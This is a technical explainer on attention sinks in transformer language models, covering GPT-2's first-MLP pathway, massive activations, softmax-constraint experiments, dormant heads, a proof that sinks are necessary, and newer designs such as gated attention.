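For example, suppose $\hat u_1 = (1,0)$, $\hat u_2 = (0,1)$, $m_1 = (50,2)$ and $m_2 = (1,3)$. Then $\alpha$ is 50, and the new outputs are $(0,52)$ and $(51,-47)$. The large value has moved to position 2. But the swap also subtracts 50 from position 2's second coordinate, which was only 3, and this creates a large negative value that neither position had before. The researchers describe the swap as preserving magnitude, which is roughly true at position 1 in this example but not at position 2.

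Moving the signal is also a harsher test than deleting it, because position 2 can then draw attention away from position 1. That may be why the sink kept only 6.2 per cent of its strength after this swap but 50.3 per cent without any MLPs. The table covers only attention to position 1, so it doesn't show how much position 2 gained.

Swapping the raw signal is a weaker control than it seems. It exchanges only the part of the MLP's output that lies along the raw position embedding. If that part is small, the swap changes little and we would expect the sink to survive. The swap also leaves the raw embedding in the residual stream at position 1 unchanged. This explains an apparent conflict with the experiment on GPT-2 XL, in which swapping two position embeddings moved the sink. That experiment swapped the embeddings before the first layer, so the first MLP processed them in their new positions.

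The other swap is better evidence that later layers need the processed signal. It also left the raw embedding in place, yet the sink nearly vanished.

The MLP test is less specific. The researchers skipped all 12 MLPs because the later ones process the position embedding similarly to the first, though more weakly. The result therefore doesn't isolate the first MLP's effect, and removing every MLP damages the model so badly that its attention may change for other reasons.

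### Another study credits a later layer

Ran-Milo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Larry Dial as especially close to their own. Dial followed coordinate 447 through GPT-2 small on a short prompt that began with a special start token. The coordinate's value rose sharply at the layer 2 MLP, not in the first layer. A few of this MLP's hidden units were very active at the first position, and their output weights pointed strongly along coordinate 447.

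Layer 2 is the third layer if Dial counted from 0, as most GPT-2 code does, and the second if Dial counted from 1, so numbering can't fully explain the disagreement. More likely, the two studies measured different stages of one process. Ran-Milo's team studied how the first MLP responds to a position embedding and found a pattern with three outliers. Dial tracked the size of one outlier in the residual stream, which stays modest until a later MLP amplifies it. The swap experiment fits this explanation, because changing the signal in the first layer nearly removed the sink even though the later MLP was still in place.

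Both studies report results for layers 4 to 11, but if Dial numbered the layers from 0, Dial's are the fifth to twelfth layers instead of the fourth to eleventh.

Dial then increased coordinate 447 at the first position by 0.1, just after normalisation. In layers 4 to 11, attention to the first token rose for 99.9 per cent of combinations of head and position. Decreasing the coordinate had the opposite effect. The change in a head's score, before division by 8, is

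$$0.1 \times q_i\cdot W_K^{[447]}$$

where $W_K^{[447]}$ is the column of key weights for that coordinate. Attention rises only if this is positive, so nearly all queries in those layers must point partly along that column. The experiment involved a single short prompt, though queries on a longer one showed a similar alignment. It doesn't reveal why the queries agree. The learned query bias, which is the same in every query of a head, is the explanation that Ran-Milo's team added.

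The evidence on GPT-2 Medium is less consistent. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the first token's vector jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, and attributed the jump to attention rather than the MLP. The study tracked the length but did not block either component, so the attribution is tentative. In newer models, the evidence favours MLPs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to the MLP of a single layer, with help from the normalisation just before it, and found that sinks began in the next layer.

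### Whether a sink needs massive activations

Some models depend heavily on massive activations. Sun and colleagues set those in LLaMA2-13B to zero (zero ablation) in the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Replacing them with their average values (mean ablation) left perplexity at 4.88. The model therefore needs these activations to be large, but it uses them as constants and not to record anything about the text.

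Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in GPT-2's last four layers and found that removing the ones that dominated cosine similarity in the final layer hardly changed the model's predictions. This seems to contradict the account above, but it doesn't test whether earlier layers needed those coordinates, because most of the heads that use the sink have already run by then.

Changing how the model is trained can also remove the first token's unusually long vector while leaving most of the attention sink in place. Baroni and colleagues modified GPT-2 Medium to divide by a fixed number instead of each token's own standard deviation, then trained it further so that it could adapt. The first token's vector then stayed between about 300 and 500 long in every layer, but the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per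 cent. Part of the training objective penalised differences in vector length between positions, though the researchers also saw the lengths even out without that penalty.

The result makes sense if a sink depends more on the token's vector having a distinctive direction than on its being very long. Ordinary layer normalisation discards a vector's length, so a huge coordinate is one way to make the first token's normalised vector nearly constant. Without that normalisation, the model can presumably give the first token a recognisable direction at a moderate length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) similarly found that, in small models, two architectural changes cut massive activations by half or more without measurably weakening the sink.

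When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, massive activations disappeared, and most attention went to the extra pair. A special state at the first token is apparently unnecessary when attention can go elsewhere.

### A word at position 1

Because of this pathway, GPT-2 processes the first word of a text very differently from the same word later on, which matters for anyone studying its circuits. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11, tokens at the first position had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. They point out that a few coordinates can dominate this measure, so the figure doesn't prove that information about the word is gone. But after normalisation, any such information is in coordinates close to zero, which would make it hard for heads to use.

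In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this causes no trouble, because "When" is at position 1. If the prompt began "Mary and John went to the store" instead, the Name Movers would attend to the first position both as the recipient's name and as the sink, and an attention map couldn't separate the two. The state they read there would also have largely lost the name. Earlier heads might have copied "Mary" to other positions first. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that models do this, which would explain why massive activations appear only after the first few layers. A circuit found with such prompts could therefore use different heads for reasons unrelated to the task.

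The same applies to one-word subjects at the start of factual prompts, where this unusual state probably also explains why a single edit can wreck the model. Patching is risky when a word's position differs between the two prompts, such as a name at position 1 in one and position 5 in the other. The simplest precaution is to start every prompt with the same neutral token. In GPT-2, a word's internal state in running text is much closer to its state after some other token, even a randomly chosen one, than to its state when it is alone.

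### Induction from the first position

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that induction, which means continuing A B … A with B, fails when the first A is the first token in the sequence. When a special start token came before the first A, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When the sequence began with A, the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower.

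The model was a two-layer transformer from the software library TransformerLens, not GPT-2. It has no MLPs, so it can't have GPT-2's pathway through the first MLP. In its previous-token head, the start token attracted attention because of its token embedding, whereas in GPT-2 it makes almost no difference which word comes first. According to the post, the model was probably trained only on texts that began with the start token, so it never had to handle an ordinary word in that position.

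The exact fault is also unclear. With position embeddings alone, the previous-token head could not attend from the second position to the first, but its attention looked normal when token embeddings were included. The problem may instead be in what that head copies from the first position, or in how the induction head matches the copied information.

GPT-2 small might have a similar weakness for a different reason. Its induction heads rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 to record at B that the preceding token was A. If A is at position 1, head 4.11 reads it after the massive activation has formed, when little information about the word remains. Head 2.2 is in the third layer, and attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so this head may still read A before the largest rise in coordinate 447. We would therefore expect induction in GPT-2 to weaken but not fail completely. Comparing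 repeated random sequences with and without a filler token in front would test this.

### The sink that remains

The pathway doesn't account for the whole sink. With every query bias set to zero, position 1 still received 25.1% of the attention on average, about seven times an even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other components contribute, but leave identifying them to future work.

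Besides the bias $b_Q$, the query contains a second constant, $W_Q\beta$, because the learned shift in layer normalisation, $\beta$, is the same for every token. This constant remains when $b_Q$ is zero. The part of the query that depends on the token may also be partly constant, since the residual streams at later positions resemble one another, often with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Either could favour the first token much as the bias does.

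The sink that remains when the three key-weight columns are set to zero may be due to later tokens' low scores. Without those columns, the first token's key is little more than the key bias, which cancels in the softmax, so its remaining score is close to zero. Later tokens' keys mostly point away from the queries and tend to get negative scores, so the first token would still score higher and remain a sink.

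All ten measurements come from one trained copy of the smallest GPT-2. They don't show when the pathway forms during training, or whether the MLPs in larger GPT-2 models contribute to it in the same way. Many other models have no query biases or no position embeddings and still develop sinks, so their sinks must form in other ways.

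## Why attention sinks form, tested by training

Attention sinks form in models with very different designs, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the softmax or the training objective. Researchers have looked for it by training small models, changing one factor at a time, and by proving what a head must do to solve a particular task.

### When and where sinks appear

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes many training experiments. The researchers trained models of about 60 million parameters, similar in design to LLaMA, on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and in the final model 18.2 per cent of heads had one.

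Sinks formed regardless of how the model encoded position. With learned position embeddings, as in GPT-2, 33.1 per cent of heads had a sink, and with no position encoding, 20.4 per cent still did.

Successful training mattered more to whether sinks formed. Sinks disappeared when the researchers trained models on much less text for the same number of steps, and they were weaker at low learning rates even after extra steps. Raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the share of heads with a sink, to 41.1 per cent, although predictions got slightly worse. But 15.2 per cent of heads had a sink without weight decay, so the penalty isn't the cause.

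Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. Changes to the training data show that this is only part of the reason. In the 60-million-parameter models, randomising the first two tokens of every training text moved the sink mostly to the second token (14.1 per cent of heads, against 2.0 per cent for the first). Putting one fixed token in the second or third position of every text moved the sink to that position. Nearly the whole text can attend to any of these early tokens, and training can make one other than the first the sink.

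When a text consists of one repeated token, GPT-2 XL keeps most of its first-token sinks, but the later models Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B lose theirs. The share of heads with such a sink fell from 77.0 per cent on ordinary text to 62.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL, and from more than 90 per cent to zero in the other two models. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B have no absolute position embeddings, so every copy of the token has the same internal state. In GPT-2 XL, the first copy differs from the rest because it has the first position embedding.

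### Giving spare attention somewhere else to go

The simplest explanation of sinks is that softmax forces a head to attend to some token even when none is relevant. If this is right, a model with somewhere else to put that attention should not concentrate it on the first token.

Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters each to test why attention sinks form. The first was a standard model. The second had an extra learned token, with no meaning of its own, at the start of every training text. The third used a softmax with 1 added to its denominator, which lets the attention weights add up to less than one. The table shows each model's perplexity on one book when its 1,024-token cache included different numbers of tokens from the start of the text.

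| Model | No first tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

As intended, the model needed only the learned token from the start of the text, and it did about as well as the standard model on ordinary benchmarks. The token drew attention in every layer, even the lowest ones, where the standard model attended mostly to nearby tokens. But the model also came to depend on this token much more than the standard model depended on its first tokens.

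The altered softmax was less successful. Evicting the first tokens raised perplexity to 29,214, even though the 1 stayed in the denominator, so the model must still have been using those tokens as sinks.

A general formula suggests why. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score after division by $\sqrt{d}$, and add a term $E_i$ to the denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{E_i + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

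The standard softmax has $E_i = 0$ and the altered one has $E_i = 1$. If three tokens all score −4, their exponentials add up to 0.055, and with $E_i = 1$ the head gives them only 5 per cent of its attention in total. With 1,000 such tokens, the exponentials add up to 18.3 and the head gives them 95 per cent. In a long text, a fixed 1 can therefore switch a head off only if the scores fall lower. A real token can do so without lower scores elsewhere, because training can raise its own score as far as necessary.

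*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested a more flexible version, in which every head had its own learned key $k^*$ paired with a value of zero. Here $E_i = \exp(q_i\cdot k^*/\sqrt{d})$, which can change with the query. In the trained model, 73.3 per cent of heads gave the learned key more than 30 per cent of their attention, and no head gave the first token that much. Adding a learned value without a learned key left the ordinary sink almost unchanged.

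The researchers then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector. With a vector of length 5, the share of heads that used the learned key as a sink fell to 44.4 per cent. At length 20, it fell to 1.5 per cent, and 25.9 per cent of heads used the first token instead. This is strong evidence that sinks in these models mainly serve to absorb attention without adding anything to the residual stream.

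The learned key barely improved the models, however. Prediction error was 3.72 with it and 3.73 without it, although four times as many heads had a sink for spare attention. The first token was apparently already an adequate sink in the standard model.

### Attention without a fixed total

Removing the fixed total tests the softmax explanation more directly. A sigmoid converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. The table compares three of the small models.

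| Attention weights | Heads with a first-token sink | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the attention weights are rescaled to a fixed total, and the sink formed only in the model with rescaling. To measure sinks the same way in the other model, the researchers had to rescale its weights afterwards. Massive activations also didn't form without the fixed total.

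The result held in models with a billion parameters, where switching from softmax to sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent. At that size, the softmax model predicted slightly better, with an error of 3.07 compared with 3.10 for the sigmoid model.

In a variant that allowed negative attention weights, only 0.2 per cent of heads had a sink, even when the weights were rescaled to constrain their total. This may be because positive and negative contributions can cancel. So sinks seem to depend on non-negative weights with a fixed total. That still doesn't explain why so many heads would have nothing useful to attend to.

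### Heads that switch on and off

One answer is that many heads do a specialised job that most texts or tokens don't need. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this with an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. The text is a string of characters, and three of them, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character copies the one before the trigger, so "h", "e" continues with "h". After any other character, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on that character and come from the works of Shakespeare.

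In a transformer trained with one head and one MLP, the head did the copying and the MLP made the other predictions. Setting the head's output to zero ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact. Setting the MLP's output to zero had nearly the opposite effect. The head was active at trigger characters, where it attended to the previous character. At all other characters it was dormant and attended mostly to the start token, which had the smallest value vector.

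Guo and colleagues argue that two changes during training reinforce each other:

1. After an ordinary character, the MLP already gives the right probabilities, so whatever the head adds makes them worse. Training raises the start token's score because its value does the least damage.
2. Once the start token receives most of the attention, its value is most of what the head adds. Training therefore makes the value smaller.
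3. The smaller value makes the start token an even better place for attention, so its score rises further.

In a simplified version of the model, if the start token's value is small and constant, its score provably grows as half the logarithm of training time, so the growth slows but doesn't stop. Training ten times as long multiplies the exponentiated score by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

The same analysis shows that the simplified model could reach the lowest possible error without a sink if the start token's value cancelled the sum of the other values. This works because the simplification assumes that every text contains the same number of each character. In real text the sum varies, so no fixed vector can always cancel it, but a strong sink works for any text.

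Guo and colleagues also trained a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. The model learned the task without forming a sink. When they trained a three-layer model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, Adam, sinks still formed, but the start token's residual stream didn't grow unusually large. This is further evidence that a sink can exist without massive activations.

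Large models also contain heads that switch on and off. In Llama 2-7B, head 16.25 is active on computer code, but on Wikipedia text it mostly attends to the first token. Zeroing its output clearly worsened predictions for code but hardly affected those for Wikipedia. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with an even simpler rule in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe had the largest value vector and the start token had the smallest.

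Guo and colleagues tested whether the two changes also coincide in a real model by examining copies of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of training. In layer 24, attention to the sinks rose rapidly and then stayed above 90 per cent. The sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while their scores rose relative to those of other tokens. These measurements fit the theory, but they come from one layer and one prompt of two short sentences.

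In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a different toy task to express the off-switch mathematically. They trained a single head to output zero for some randomly generated tokens and reproduce the others, with a fixed direction determining which tokens belonged to each group. A head that was always off could not have solved this task. The trained head learned to make the zero-output queries attend to a sink with a value close to zero, and to handle the remaining queries normally.

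They also proved a limit on the sink's value. If every query in a group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output for each is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. With 95 per cent of attention on the sink, an output no longer than 0.1 and a longest value of 10, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.63. A small value is thus unavoidable if the head is to write almost nothing while attending mainly to one token.

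### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show that models use sinks as off-switches, but not that they have to. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that models must do so for one kind of task. Ran-Milo also led the study of GPT-2's pathway.

Each input in the task is a sequence of vectors that begins with a start token. One later token is a trigger and the others are ordinary. Every token except the start token has random content, and separate coordinates mark each token's type. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. For example, if the content were a single number and the sequence were start, 4, 2 (the trigger), 7, the content of the correct outputs would be 0, 0, 3, 0.

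The main theorem concerns a model with a single softmax attention layer whose error is at most $\eta$ on every possible input. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if $\eta$ is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every position except the trigger gives the start token at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that models with smaller and smaller errors still leave some fixed share of attention, say 5 per cent, on an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero.
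2. By considering shorter sequences, Ran-Milo shows that the contributions at such a position can't just cancel one another. Each has to be almost zero by itself. A token with 5 per cent of the attention can contribute almost nothing only if its value is almost zero.
3. This applies to a whole range of random contents. The range includes two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that clearly differ in one coordinate, although both have values close to zero.
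4. Place $z$ between the start token and a trigger, then do the same with $z'$ and an identical trigger. The correct averages differ by $(z-z')/2$. Because neither token's value contributes anything, the model's two outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they contain.
5. That value points along a single line. With at least two content coordinates to choose from, the proof can pick $z$ and $z'$ so that the correct answers also differ in another direction. The model must then get at least one of them wrong by a substantial amount, which contradicts the assumption of tiny errors.

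A token has the same value whichever position attends to it. The head needs values that carry information for its output at the trigger, but it must output zero at every other position. With softmax, it can do both only by attending to the start token at those other positions.

Ran-Milo also constructed a single-layer model with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly and gives the start token no attention outside the trigger. In training, the softmax models developed sinks and the ReLU models did not.

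The theorem for several layers is weaker. It guarantees a near-total sink in at least one layer and at one non-trigger position, but it doesn't identify the layer or the position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the start token almost no attention while others had strong sinks.

Neither theorem applies directly to GPT-2. The proofs cover models with only attention layers, whereas an MLP in GPT-2 could remove an unwanted contribution after a head had written it. GPT-2 also doesn't need a worst-case error close to zero. The theorem also assumes a task in which a head must sometimes be off, so it can't show that predicting text requires such heads. The examples from Llama and Gemma are better evidence for that.

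### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks help the whole network keep tokens distinct. Every attention layer adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. After many layers, the vectors could become so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Attention to a sink with a small value vector would slow this mixing.

Their argument uses a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

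$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(L)}$$

Information can travel from $i$ to $j$ along each path, one step per layer. The $\bar A$ terms are the attention weights along the path, summed over heads, with an extra term for information that stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If every step between different tokens has a weight of 0.2, a path with two such steps contributes 0.04. If a sink takes attention away from those tokens and reduces each weight to 0.02, the same path contributes 0.0004. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual effect could be much smaller in both cases.

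They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by replacing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and measuring how much each token's state changed. The effect spread much more widely without the start token.

However, leaving out the start token may worsen a model's predictions as well as remove the sink. Barbero and colleagues trained their own models of about 120 million parameters, some of which always had a start token in first position. When that token was left out of those models' input, the share of heads with a sink fell from 90.8 to 0.05 per cent, and prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token in a similar way, the experiment compares a normal model with one that predicts badly, and such a model might spread changes more widely for reasons other than the missing sink. In models trained without start tokens, the first ordinary token became the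 sink in about 65 per cent of heads.

The mixing account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, because longer texts have more tokens to mix. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this with models trained on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and common at 2,048, while prediction error was similar. But the off-switch explanation also predicts this, because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens that a dormant head must not attend to.

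Larger models should have more sinks too. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the start token at least 80 per cent of their attention was 46.0 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.5 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78.3 per cent in the 405-billion model. (The paper's introduction calls the last figure a share of attention, but it is a share of heads.)

This pattern may not be general. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared models of different sizes in five families, including GPT-2, and found that sinks grew with size only in Pythia. That comparison counted any head above 30 per cent, so it could miss existing sinks that became stronger. Larger models may also have more specialised heads that are dormant on most text. The two explanations are compatible, because a head that writes nothing also does not mix information between tokens.

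### Sinks that carry information

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue that some sinks do something more useful than absorb spare attention. In their "catch, tag, release" mechanism, a group of tokens attends to the same sink, which adds the same vector to each of them. Later layers can then use this vector as a label to find the group.

Fesser and colleagues showed that a sink can learn to distribute information when a task requires it, and they call this kind a broadcast sink. They trained a two-layer transformer to copy a transformed version of one selected token into every position. The first layer learned to attend mainly to that token, whose value vector had as large a norm as those of ordinary tokens. This layer's attention map would look much like a dormant head's, since both have nearly all their weight on one token.

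They found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. In DINOv2-G, the off-switch sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcast sinks were mostly in later layers, had value vectors of normal length, and added nearly the same vector to every token, up to a scaling factor. Interventions supported the distinction. Setting an off-switch sink's value to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted the model. Removing a broadcast sink's value did affect the model.

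This evidence doesn't transfer easily to GPT-2. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can gather information from the whole image before passing it on. GPT-2's first token can't attend to the text that follows it, and its state is almost the same whatever the word is, so it has little information about the text to pass on. It could still supply a constant label, since the queries would determine which tokens received it. The sink's value matters in Llama-3.1-8B, but Cunningham and Cirone attribute this to cancellation instead of labelling.

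*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes weaker sinks that form at other tokens in the middle layers and last for only some of the remaining layers. A sink later in the text could hold information about what came before it, but in OLMo-7B, the value of a full stop that acted as a sink shrank during training, as the first token's did. This suggests that it too served as an off-switch.

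### Replacements built into newer models

Some recent open models have less need for a sink because their design lets a head give almost no attention to any token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each head has a learned number $b$ that sets the extra term in the softmax denominator to $E_i = e^b$. The 160-million-parameter experiment used the same softmax but fixed this term at 1. For example, if $b$ is 4, the extra term is 54.6, and three tokens that each score 0 receive only 5 per cent of the attention between them. If one of them scores 8 instead, it receives 98 per cent. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a similar term.

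Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, leaves the softmax alone and reduces the head's output afterwards:

$$\text{gated output}_i = g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the result then goes through the output matrix. The gate $g_i$ depends on the attending token, not on the tokens it attends to. If the softmax produces a meaningless average of 1.0 and the gate is 0.02, the head passes on only 0.02. The same values can therefore be informative for one position and have almost no effect at another. The standard softmax in Ran-Milo's proof can't achieve this without a sink. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use this kind of gate.

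Neither design contradicts the theorem. Ran-Milo's argument extends to any attention whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases the weight on another. The weights in gpt-oss can add up to almost zero, and a gate can shrink the output whatever the weights are. A sink is therefore necessary for this task under ordinary softmax attention, but not in transformers generally. Consistent with this, Llama 3, which uses neither design, has strong sinks, while Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b have almost none.

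Ran-Milo warns that training a model with an ordinary softmax to avoid its first token may be counterproductive, because the model might lose its ability to switch heads off or develop a sink at another token, head or layer. Fesser and colleagues observed something similar when they gave vision transformers registers, which are extra learned tokens. The registers took over most of the attention that other sinks had received and became sinks of both kinds.

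In the same study, gates eliminated the off-switch sinks that Fesser and colleagues could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding a separate route for information shared by all tokens reduced that increase, although some broadcast sinks remained. If language models behave similarly, a gate would replace only one of the sink's possible functions.
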